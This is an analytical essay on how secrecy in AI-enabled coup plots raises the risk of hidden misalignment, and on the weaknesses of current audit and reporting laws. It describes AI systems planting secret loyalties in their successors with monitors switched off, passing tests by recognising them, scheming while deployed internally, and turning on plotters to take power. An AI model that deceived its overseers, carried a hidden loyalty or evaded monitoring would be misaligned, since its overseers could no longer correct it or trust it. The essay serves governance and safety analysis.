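# How secrecy and small teams in an AI-enabled power grab raise the risk of misaligned AI

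## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An AI-enabled power grab is an attempt by one person or a small group to use AI systems to illegitimately take or keep control of a state or another dominant institution. The plotters have good reason to hide their work from colleagues, auditors and the public. This secrecy may harm the plotters as well as everyone else. With fewer people checking the AI systems, more flaws survive, and the systems may end up pursuing aims that nobody intended.

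In a fictional case that illustrates the worry, the US government puts the development of its most advanced AI under a single authority, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. Once the project has a system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons, and an AI adviser that only he can access proposes making every future system secretly loyal to him. The AI workforce does so, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside testers don't detect it, because no other organisation comes close to Prometheus in ability. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that run on these systems. When the President tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House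 and declares himself head of state.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar tell this story in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize a country. In the story, the plan succeeds and the AI systems do exactly what Reeves wants, but he would have had little way to know that. An AI system proposed the plan, other AI systems carried it out, and by then he had removed the people who might have examined either. If the AI adviser had been pursuing something else all along, the story would read the same up to its last line. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote a similar scenario about a company's chief executive, acknowledges in its closing notes that a takeover with loyal AI looks basically identical from the outside to one in which the AI exploits the executive and later turns on him.

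### Aligned with whom?

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the alignment problem as the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue goals that match human values or interests, including the interests of developers and deployers. That definition covers both a system that serves people in general and one that serves whoever gives it orders. The second, narrower kind is operator alignment, in which the system reliably pursues what the operator wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else.

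The distinction matters because operator alignment makes a coup easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma about AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability). A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, while an aligned one would give the few people who control it more power than anyone can plausibly be trusted with. Plotters want the second outcome, so their plan depends on operator alignment. Whether secrecy makes them less likely to achieve it is a separate question from whether their plan is immoral.

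An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or breaks limits in ways that the people directing it did not intend. A coding system that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work is misaligned in a small way, and its users will sooner or later notice. Forethought points out that few people would attempt a coup with an obviously misaligned system. The remaining risk is hidden misalignment, which ordinary tests do not reveal, either because nobody tried the conditions that bring it out or because the system conceals it.

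A secret loyalty can look much like misalignment from outside, but somebody put it there deliberately. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, its "principal", without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. According to the paper, developers can already train open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) to have secret loyalties that escape black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Reeves plans to make the system secretly loyal to himself, but if a foreign service or a rival had planted its own loyalty there, the system would be misaligned from his point of view.

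The argument depends largely on this overlap. Forethought recommends looking for secret loyalties through alignment audits, in which people with full access to a model's internals and training data investigate whether it has hidden objectives. Such an audit might find a flaw that Reeves would want to know about, but it might also reveal the model's secret loyalty to him. He cannot easily let auditors look for flaws without risking that they discover this loyalty.

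### Why a passed test proves little

Developers have no reliable way to make an AI system aligned, so they cannot infer that a system is aligned from how they built it. Pistillo and colleagues quote an admission from industry leaders that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Developers therefore have to rely on tests, which show only how a system behaves while it is being tested. A misaligned system that can tell it is in a test behaves well there, just as an aligned one does.

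A pass is much weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned system can usually recognise the test. As an invented example, suppose a system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and an aligned system would always pass. If a misaligned system would fail 50% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 5%. If it usually recognises the test and fails only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%.

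Current systems seem to be moving toward the second figure. Pistillo and colleagues write that AI models are getting better at recognising evaluations and changing their behaviour to suit. They also report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, such as "Hacker-Opus". A deeper examination, for instance of the weights and training records, might still have told them apart. But that takes people with access and time, and a covert project (one whose real purpose its leaders hide from most colleagues, overseers and the public) has few such people by design. Testers also cannot fully reproduce the situation that matters most, in which a system really is in a position to take control.

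### Three kinds of power grab

Forethought expects the danger to come mainly from military officials, heads of state and the leaders of AI projects. Power grabs can conveniently be sorted by which of these groups is plotting.

In a military power grab, officers overthrow the civilian government. In one of the report's scenarios, most military personnel rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers with clearance for the most advanced hacking tools break into that system and use it to tell everyone at once that the army already supports the coup. In an executive coup, a sitting head of government removes the checks on the office. In the report's scenario, a leader with sole access to a vast AI workforce skilled in persuasion and law wins landslides, prosecutes opponents selectively, stages a cyberattack to justify emergency powers and then dissolves the legislature. A corporate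 power grab starts inside an AI company. In that scenario, the company replaces its staff with AI and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones.

Other sources classify the threats differently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds foreign enemies to the list of those who might capture an automated military. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Davidson classifies threats by method, distinguishing subverting an existing army from building a private force ("self-built hard power"). Classifying threats by who the plotters are is more useful for understanding how secrecy affects misalignment, because their identity bears on how much they must hide and who built their AI.

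An executive coup can happen openly. Forethought imagines a popular president who announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put his directives first, and who continues despite media outcry and resignations. Many people could examine those systems, at least at the start, so an argument based on secrecy applies less to him. Officers who plot a coup often use systems built by an outside supplier, which may have run its ordinary checks before any plot existed. The argument applies most clearly to company executives, who can tamper with the training process itself but have to hide this from their own engineers. Reeves runs a government project, but he is in the same position as the executives in this respect.

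### What AI changes about coups

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Forethought identifies three risk factors that AI would add if it became much more capable than the systems of 2025.

**AI that is loyal to institutional leaders.** Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Leaders of a project that large normally have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable, but a leader whose AI workforce obeys him would not need to. Forethought does not expect such obedience by default, but describes how it might arise. Engineers at an AI company ask for ethical constraints on a new system, management replies that these would hurt productivity, and the system ends up following any legal instruction.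 Models may favour leaders even without such a decision. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports that in tests of eight frontier models, their choices tended to favour the personal incentives of the CEO they reported to, although nobody had instructed them to do so. Favouring a CEO in business recommendations is far from obeying one in a coup, but it does suggest that a leader surrounded by such systems would hear little about the faults in his own plans.

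**Secret loyalties.** An executive could direct today's AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI systems. Each generation would then build it into the next, until the military was using the compromised systems.

A few executives or officials might keep exclusive access to the most powerful AI systems, citing security or productivity. They could then use millions of copies to work on strategy, weapons design and hacking, while everyone else has only weaker systems.

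The three reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI can plant secret loyalties, and exclusive access keeps outsiders too far behind to detect them. Forethought presents this as a reason to fear coups, but the same facts matter for misalignment. A leader who replaces his staff with obedient AI loses the colleagues who might have spotted a fault, and if he also keeps the best systems to himself, no outsider has a comparable system with which to check them. Calling the AI "loyal" assumes operator alignment. The report acknowledges that people who had unknowingly failed to align their AI might still attempt a coup, and might succeed temporarily before the AI systems took power for themselves.

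Real companies have moved some way toward Reeves's arrangement for ordinary commercial reasons. AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that human staff at frontier companies review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. People at these companies still set the broad direction and make the most important decisions, and as far as anyone knows, they are not hiding plans for a coup from their colleagues.

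### The chain

The claim that secrecy makes misalignment more likely, and more dangerous, has seven links.

1. Plotters need secrecy, because people who learned of the plan could expose it or stop it.
2. Secrecy keeps the group small and excludes reviewers, inside the organisation and outside it.
3. The plotters choose those who remain for loyalty, at some cost in skill and in willingness to object.
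4. Flaws that other people would have caught stay in the system.
5. AI reviewers do not fully make up the loss, since they may share blind spots with the systems they check (flaws that reviewers with similar training all tend to miss) or be misaligned themselves.
6. The plotters go ahead anyway, because they accept the risk or do not see it.
7. They depend on the flawed system at the moment of greatest danger, when, as Finnveden has argued, they must trust it to seize power and can find few humans willing to help control it.

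Daniel Kokotajlo has made a related argument against secret AGI projects in general, whatever their leaders intend. A scenario by the AI Futures Project shows how quickly the early links in the chain can follow from one another. In it, a company's chief executive lacks the expertise to plant a secret loyalty and is uncomfortable asking his engineers for something potentially treasonous. He turns to an unmonitored copy of the company's AI that never refuses a request. A few submissive employees give him the missing permissions, on the pretext of an investigation into spies, and the AI plants the loyalty with the monitors off. The story ends well for him because it assumes that alignment works, though it also assumes that nobody can confidently assess an AI system's goals. The group notes the tension between those two assumptions. Without the assumption that alignment works, the story would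 follow the whole chain.

Each step in this argument can fail. A head of government may act openly and lose few reviewers. A tiny group may include excellent engineers, or may take over a system that a large, open team has already examined carefully. Present tests perform so poorly that the missing reviewers might have caught nothing anyway. AI reviewers may turn out to be better than the people they replace. Plotters may also be scared off. The AI Futures Project hopes that some will be, since to go ahead an executive would need to be unreasonably confident in AI whose goals he cannot inspect. Those who do go ahead may keep enough human forces to survive a betrayal by the AI.

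If the links were independent and each held with a probability of 80%, all seven would hold only about one time in five. That figure is too low in one respect, because most of the links are matters of degree: a project that loses half its reviewers still loses some oversight. It may also be too low because the links are probably not independent. A leader who picks his staff for loyalty is also likely to hear fewer warnings, and so to go ahead. In any case, the claim is only that a covert project runs a higher risk of hidden misalignment than the same project would run in the open with the same technology. This could be true even if most plotters ended up with AI that served them faithfully.

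## Why plotters keep the group small

Plotters risk exposure each time they ask another person for help. In Forethought's story, Reeves avoids this risk by relying on AI. If he instead asked an engineer to make the next system secretly loyal to him, the engineer could refuse, and would then know about the plan with no stake in it. An engineer who agreed might still let the plan slip to a friend, or lose his nerve and warn the authorities before somebody else did.

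The risk that an insider exposes the plot depends on what that person stands to gain or lose. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when defectors risk little and gain a lot. Edward Snowden, the contractor who revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), faced heavy punishment, but according to *Suspicious conspiracy theories* the rewards of disclosure outweighed it. Plotters can threaten their helpers and promise them a share of power, but they have little control over what the government offers, and a government that learns of a coup in time has strong reason to protect whoever warned it.

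Governments stop some plots early. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry of coups around the world, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 thwarted conspiracies, about a quarter of the total. The true share could be very different, because a plot that its members quietly dropped may leave no record, and a government can invent a plot to justify arrests. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* describes a similar dataset that takes its counts of thwarted plots from the reports of government officials.

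### How the risk grows

Let q be the chance that any one insider discloses the plan in a given month, n the number of insiders and t the number of months. One person stays silent for one month with probability 1 − q. The secret survives only if all n people stay silent in all t months, so the chance of at least one disclosure is

1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

provided that q is the same for everyone and that the insiders act independently.

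Suppose q, each insider's chance of disclosing the plot in a given month, is 0.2%, a made-up figure that describes fairly discreet people. Over 12 months, the chance of a disclosure is about 21% with ten insiders and about 91% with a hundred. It is about 2% with a single plotter, who can still give himself away. The chance reaches 50% at roughly 346 person-months, which is 29 people for a year or ten people for almost three years.

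The risk of exposure depends as much on how long a secret must be kept as on how many people know it. A hundred people keeping a secret for one month run a risk of about 18%, slightly less than ten people over a year. Plotters could therefore involve more people if they moved fast, but that option is less useful to someone who plants a secret loyalty in an AI system and then waits for the army to adopt it.

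The formula probably understates how much each extra person adds to the chance that somebody talks. It leaves out people who hear the proposal and turn it down. Plotters also start with the people they trust most, so q tends to rise as the group grows. But insiders may not act independently. If one event, such as an order to shoot protesters, would make many of them talk at once, the chance that somebody talks is lower than the formula gives for the same average q.

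### What past conspiracies can tell plotters

The best-known attempt to estimate such a rate from real cases is Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He asked whether popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, could be true given how many people would have had to keep quiet. He used three scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study (in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis) and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each scandal's chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time it broke. He then calculated the lowest leak rate per person consistent with that assumption, given the number of people and years involved.

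| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | about 4 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | about 4 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | about 245 |

At the lowest estimated leak rate, a conspiracy that needs constant upkeep could keep its chance of exposure below 5% for five years with at most about 2,500 people, or for ten years with at most 1,257. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had been in on a moon hoax, it would almost certainly have come out within four years. Grimes concluded that conspiracies that stay secret probably do so because few people are involved, rather than because their members are unusually discreet.

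A q of 0.2% a month is about 2.4% a year, roughly 100 to 5,800 times Grimes's rates. Even at his highest rate, a hundred plotters would have only about a 2% chance of exposure in a year, so they would gain little by keeping the group smaller. But his rates are so low largely because he counted whole institutions, which he did deliberately to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. For the NSA he used its entire staff, and for the FBI he used 500 forensic staff, although only 28 agents were specifically involved in the discredited hair analysis. If those 28 were the only people who could have talked, the same method gives about 0.44% per person per year. At that rate, which is still well below the one in the made-up example, ten people would have about a 4% chance of exposure over a year and a hundred about 35%, so the size of the group would matter.

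A reader called nmrqip pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that some of the paper's curves showed the total chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes accepted the error in a *Correction* that March, but it affected only groups that shrink as members die or leave, so the results for groups of constant size stood. The choice of data is a more serious problem. Days after publication, Martin Robbins complained in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the head counts were guesswork, and that the sample included no conspiracies of ten or twenty people and none that had stayed secret. Leaving out conspiracies that stayed secret makes the estimated rate too high, while counting everyone at an institution as a conspirator makes it too low, and nobody knows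 which error is larger. Plotters cannot look up their own q either, which gives them a reason to be cautious.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) gives the fullest criticism, including the philosopher M Dentith's point that none of the three whistleblowers had been a conspirator. Snowden, Frederic Whitehurst at the FBI and Peter Buxtun at the Public Health Service each came across wrongdoing by other people in or around their own institution. If that is typical, plotters have to limit how many colleagues could find out, as well as how many people they tell. In an AI company, those colleagues include the people who test the models and read the training records.

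Hagen also doubts that disclosure always ends a conspiracy. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over several years, and they ignored him. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals. Many conspiracies need secrecy only until they succeed, which for a power grab may mean until nobody can reverse it. Some leaks would therefore do plotters no harm, but they can't tell in advance which ones, and a damaging leak could put them in prison.

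### A few dozen people

Leaders may keep an AGI project secret even if they aren't plotting to seize power. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that secrecy is dangerous whatever the leaders intend. He defines AGI as AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task, and he thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train it before the end of the decade. He guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this gap, even while they use the system to build more powerful ones, because they would fear a public backlash and would not want to spur on their rivals. Privately, they might also worry about being shut down, as the Manhattan Project's leaders worried about Congress.

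By default, a few dozen people would be responsible for making the newest systems trustworthy and finding out whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials would read their reports and decide what to do. Kokotajlo gives examples of what they would read: the system seems to behave well but might be pretending, and a redesign might let people monitor its high-level thoughts but would take time and money, produce a weaker system and perhaps not work. These decision-makers would already have approved the current methods, and he expects them to be motivated to believe those methods were sound. They would also hesitate to consult outside experts, since each one might leak information.

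He predicts that the most likely result is misaligned superhuman AI that this small group believes is aligned. He argues that some alignment failures lead the system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once systems are more capable than their overseers and have wide permissions, one such failure could be catastrophic, and he expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few.

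The odds he gives are less definite than the prediction, and he describes them as what he would say if forced to guess. They add up to 95% and include two categories that he never defines. The five kinds of misalignment he defines get 45% in total, and one of them is a system that does exactly what its selfish creators wanted, which is operator alignment. He also says, without giving a measurement, that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to checking the systems. This is plausible as a head count, because he wants companies to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. That is 250 times as many people as a team of forty, though they would not necessarily find 250 times as many flaws.

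Kokotajlo used to think that openness would set off a race, won by whoever cut the most corners on safety, and that the best protection against bad actors was for good ones to reach AGI first. He now favours more openness. He thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He also thinks he underestimated the danger of concentrated power, because even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse it. Under his proposal, the public would know what the systems can do, and scientists could study them and criticise the developer's case for their safety, but the developer would keep the weights secret.

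Some commenters on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* disagreed. One argued that publishing internal results would speed up other American companies by pointing them to the right research and helping them attract investment, and also worried about misuse. Another replied that monitoring and a limit of ten thousand researchers would contain much of the misuse risk, and that the main question is whether a closer race would make companies spend less on safety. A third doubted that a lead of a few months could be kept very secret, since everyone can see which problems come next. These comments concern whether openness is wise overall, and don't dispute the narrower claim that a secret project has fewer people checking its AI.

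### Whom plotters let in

Kokotajlo expects even power-hungry leaders to tell one outsider, the President. If they didn't, a whistleblower might prompt him to close the project. If he were already part of it, his first thought would be that the whistleblower was a traitor.

It is safer for plotters to include some people than to leave them out. In the AI Futures Project's October 2025 scenario, in which a company's chief executive takes power, a plot that includes the heads of security and alignment has more ways to attack the company's systems and leaves fewer people to blow the whistle. In Daniel Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (August 2025), Davidson says the ideal coalition for a corporate plot would combine the team that shapes a model's personality and goals late in training with the team that tests for accidental misalignment. A small group might therefore include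 a very good safety researcher, but probably not many, and a researcher who found a problem could not take it to anyone outside the plot.

The chief executive in the AI Futures scenario tells nobody about his plan, not even the employees who give him the access he needs. He acts in August 2027, before the government can impose the oversight that officials are starting to call for. When a committee of company and government representatives takes over the major decisions, its members think they control the AI, but it already answers to him. The heads of rival companies suspect him, but officials attribute their suspicion to envy. Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive becomes dictator in this way, assuming AI itself does not take over. Because a misaligned system would make an AI takeover likely, the estimates don't measure how often such a plan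 would end with the AI betraying the plotter.

A plotter can act alone when AI does the work. Until now, a tiny group could keep a secret better than a large one but could not do as much. An obedient AI workforce largely removes this tradeoff. With the made-up figures above, going from a hundred insiders to one cuts the yearly risk of disclosure from about 91% to about 2%. It also removes 99 people who might have noticed that something was wrong with the AI.

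AI workers could in principle refuse or report the plan too. Kokotajlo expects the small group to decide, among other things, whether the AIs should do so. The leak formula would predict that risk poorly, because copies of one model share the same training. A thousand copies might all keep quiet where a thousand people would not, or the first copy to see the plan might report it.

### Who has to hide

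The secrecy argument applies less to heads of state, whom Davidson contrasts with company chiefs. He tells Filan that a president can do everything "in plain sight". The president can claim that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, just as soldiers follow a chain of command, and defeat his opponents as they object. He could also use secret loyalties, but they are technically difficult and he may not need them. If he acted openly, engineers, journalists and legislators would know that the systems obeyed him, and he would have less reason to stop anyone from testing whether they did.

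His plan would still be unsafe if he acted openly, because he could be wrong about whether his AI was aligned, but secrecy would not cause that failure. Secrecy would matter again if he used private access to the best AI to plan hidden loyalties, or classified the systems so that few people could examine them.

A company that plants a secret loyalty in its AI has to hide it indefinitely from its own staff, customers and outside testers. Davidson imagines somebody inventing a new test five years later and running it on a stored copy of the model. Training records might survive too. A careful plotter would therefore lock down the weights and prevent any test he had not approved. Davidson treats this mainly as a reason why a corporate coup is harder than an executive one, since the plotters may conclude that they would get caught and give up. If they go ahead, the same precautions keep out the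 people who could tell them whether the AI is actually loyal to them.

Military plotters are somewhere in between. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to. Officers therefore need secrecy beforehand and as much publicity as possible on the day, which is why they seize radio stations. If they plan to use a supplier's AI unaltered, they have to hide only their intentions, but if they secretly alter it first, they have the same problem as the company.

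The secrecy argument therefore applies when the plotters must hide what they have done to the AI. It applies to most corporate power grabs, to government projects run like Reeves's, and to officers who tamper with military systems, but not to a president who openly demands obedient AI.

Honest projects also keep secrets. A company may restrict access to its models because it fears foreign spies. Some barriers even make plots harder. Davidson recommends keeping teams apart so that those who train a model cannot see the alignment team's tests and teach it to pass them. A plot adds to the risk only to the extent that it excludes more people than good security would. The difference could be small in a heavily classified project, where perhaps only a few dozen people have access anyway. But a security officer can admit an outside expert after vetting her. Plotters can't rely on the same vetting,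 because an expert who would never sell secrets to a foreign power might be the first to report a coup.

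## Which audits and reports a covert project could avoid

A company can legally refuse most outside testing of its AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), but as of the end of 2026, none of these laws requires a company to let outsiders test a model before the company uses it. They mainly require companies to write reports about themselves, so plotters would have to falsify some of those reports or hide the real project from the people who write them.

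### What companies must report

The other two states largely copied California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, how they use third parties to assess them, and how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law sets no minimum for third-party testing, so a company could apparently comply by doing very little testing and describing what it did.

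When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. A model used only by the company's own staff is exempt from this duty, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. For internal use, the company instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office keeps these summaries confidential and has no power under SB 53 to inspect the models.

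Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, whether or not they have released the model. One kind of incident that comes close to hidden misalignment is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This counts even if nobody was hurt. But the 15 days begin only when somebody notices the deception, and a covert project has few people who might notice it. A secret loyalty could arguably count too if the model deceived the company's own monitors, but a chief executive who ordered the loyalty would be unlikely to report it.

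The law's definition of catastrophic risk fits misaligned AI better than obedient AI. It covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A bloodless takeover by a chief executive with loyal AI might not qualify, so an honest employee could assess every risk on the list and have no reason to look for a takeover plot.

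New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of two earlier laws, one of them New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers in Illinois must report incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Because the two laws are so similar, New York's rules probably cover internal models in much the same way.

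### Who audits, and what they look at

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that legislators dropped the audit requirement in response to opponents' concerns, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure.

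Illinois has since become the first state to require audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and to assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety, but the task is closer to a financial audit than to an alignment audit. If a company had promised in its framework to test for hidden objectives, the auditor could check that staff had run the tests but would not necessarily examine a model. The audit might also miss a project that plotters had kept out of the company's records.

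In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may sell audits of compliance with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their records for ten years. SB 813 adds a higher tier of "independent verification organisations", which must show the state that they can assess the risks of AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered officials to have much of this ready in 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

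Neither law obliges a developer to hire an auditor. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly rules out such a duty. A company that volunteers for an audit can cite it in court if it is sued over harm from its AI, which may persuade ordinary companies. This is a weak incentive for plotters, who have more to fear from discovery than from a lawsuit.

Auditors who depend on the companies for work may also hesitate to challenge them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). An auditor under that pressure might accept a company's explanation for why a project is off limits.

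The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and impose fines. These powers mainly cover models on the EU market. The Act's preamble excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this exclusion covers a model that a company uses only to build its next product.

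American companies have also made promises that no law requires. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary deal to "self-police" AI development, as CBS News put it in *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI had promised to match this.

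Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could do more than any of the audits above to expose a covert project. They might see models long before release and notice that a project was closed to them. But that depends on what the company lets them see, and the leaders who invited them can ask them to leave.

| Check | What triggers it | Who performs it | Does it reach models used only internally? |
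|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: transparency report | Release to third parties | The developer | No |
| SB 53: internal-use summary | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | The developer, for the state | Yes |
| SB 53: incident report | Discovery of an incident | The developer | Yes |
| RAISE Act: reports | Similar to SB 53 | The developer | Probably |
| SB 315: reports | Similar to SB 53 | The developer | Yes |
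| SB 315: audit | Every year from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | Indirectly, through company controls |
| SB 813 and AB 1405: audits | The developer's choice | A registered auditor | Only if the developer agrees |
| EU AI Act | Mainly a model's presence on the EU market | The developer and the Commission | Mostly not |
| White House Accord | The companies' promise | The companies and an outside auditor | Unclear |
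| Embedded evaluators | The companies' promise | Outside evaluators | Yes, if the company gives access |

### Models that never leave the company

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), before any of these state laws existed, that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent". They define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The most advanced systems will exist inside the companies that build them first, and those companies may have growing reasons to keep them there. A system that automates AI research helps its owner build a better one, so the leading company can pull further ahead by using its best model internally instead of selling it. Some systems might never be released.

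Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. A company might unknowingly hand its AI research over to a scheming system, one that covertly pursues misaligned goals, and that system could gather resources undetected. Or the company itself might gain enough power, without outsiders noticing, to disrupt democratic institutions. Both could happen at once in a covert project.

They also examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the US and the EU, and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use. Five months later, California's SB 53 defined the term too narrowly to include internal use, but the confidential summaries it requires do cover it. The gap is therefore smaller than it was in early 2025. At least one state official should now receive a document about the risks of models the public has never heard of, though the company writes it.

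SB 53 requires only part of what the report recommended. The report recommended that companies test for scheming before internal use, decide who may use the most advanced systems and for what, and set up two internal bodies to supervise this. It also recommended that they share safety information with selected staff and government agencies, and prepare emergency plans with governments. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover a review before the company uses a model extensively in-house, but the company decides what the review involves and doesn't have to restrict who may use the model. A rule on who may use the model would matter in a case like Reeves's, where only the leader can consult the AI adviser.

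California may soon go further. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* announced recommendations to require independent testing through training, development and deployment. Testing during training would cover models before anyone decided whether to release them. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verifiers would get sufficient access to the models and give the state unredacted findings. The experts who advised on the plan also want the state to consider assigning auditors itself, which would ease the pressure Saurous described.

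None of this is law yet. Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue an order to help agencies prepare for bills that legislators had drafted but not passed, CalMatters reported in *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The new legislature meets briefly on 7 December and reconvenes on 4 January, when Newsom's successor takes office. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) reports that the legislative expert Chris Micheli expects it to take up AI regulation then.

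### Whom the law protects for speaking up

If no outsider can inspect a model, exposing a covert project depends on insiders. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel, but need not pass a complaint to an officer accused in it.

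SB 53's whistleblower protections may cover the wrong people if the danger is a plot. Davidson's ideal coalition for a corporate plot includes the team that tests for accidental misalignment, so plotters would try to recruit some of the covered employees. The person most likely to expose them might be an engineer on another team who sees an odd training run. Contractors can also expose secrets, as Snowden did, but legislators removed them from SB 53's protections before passing the bill. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but an engineer who has only seen something suspicious may not know whether it breaks any law.

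The Illinois law also creates confidential channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees. Such protection could do more to catch plotters than another compliance audit would.

### Military and classified projects

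Most of these rules have exemptions for national security. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or where federal law overrides it. Companies may redact their published documents for national security, though they must keep the originals for five years. A project that the government ran itself, like Reeves's, would probably avoid the heavier duties, since they apply only above a $500 million revenue threshold and the project would have no revenue. States also have little power to regulate federal agencies. The EU AI Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

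Classified projects face other checks, from inspectors general, congressional committees and the armed forces' own testers and lawyers, who can see material that no public auditor could. Officers plotting below the top of the chain of command may find these checks harder to avoid than any that a company faces. The checks are much weaker against a president, who can replace inspectors general (Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025) and whose officials decide much of what Congress sees.

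Officers who alter a supplier's model on a classified network need not tell the supplier's auditors, who would have checked only the original version.

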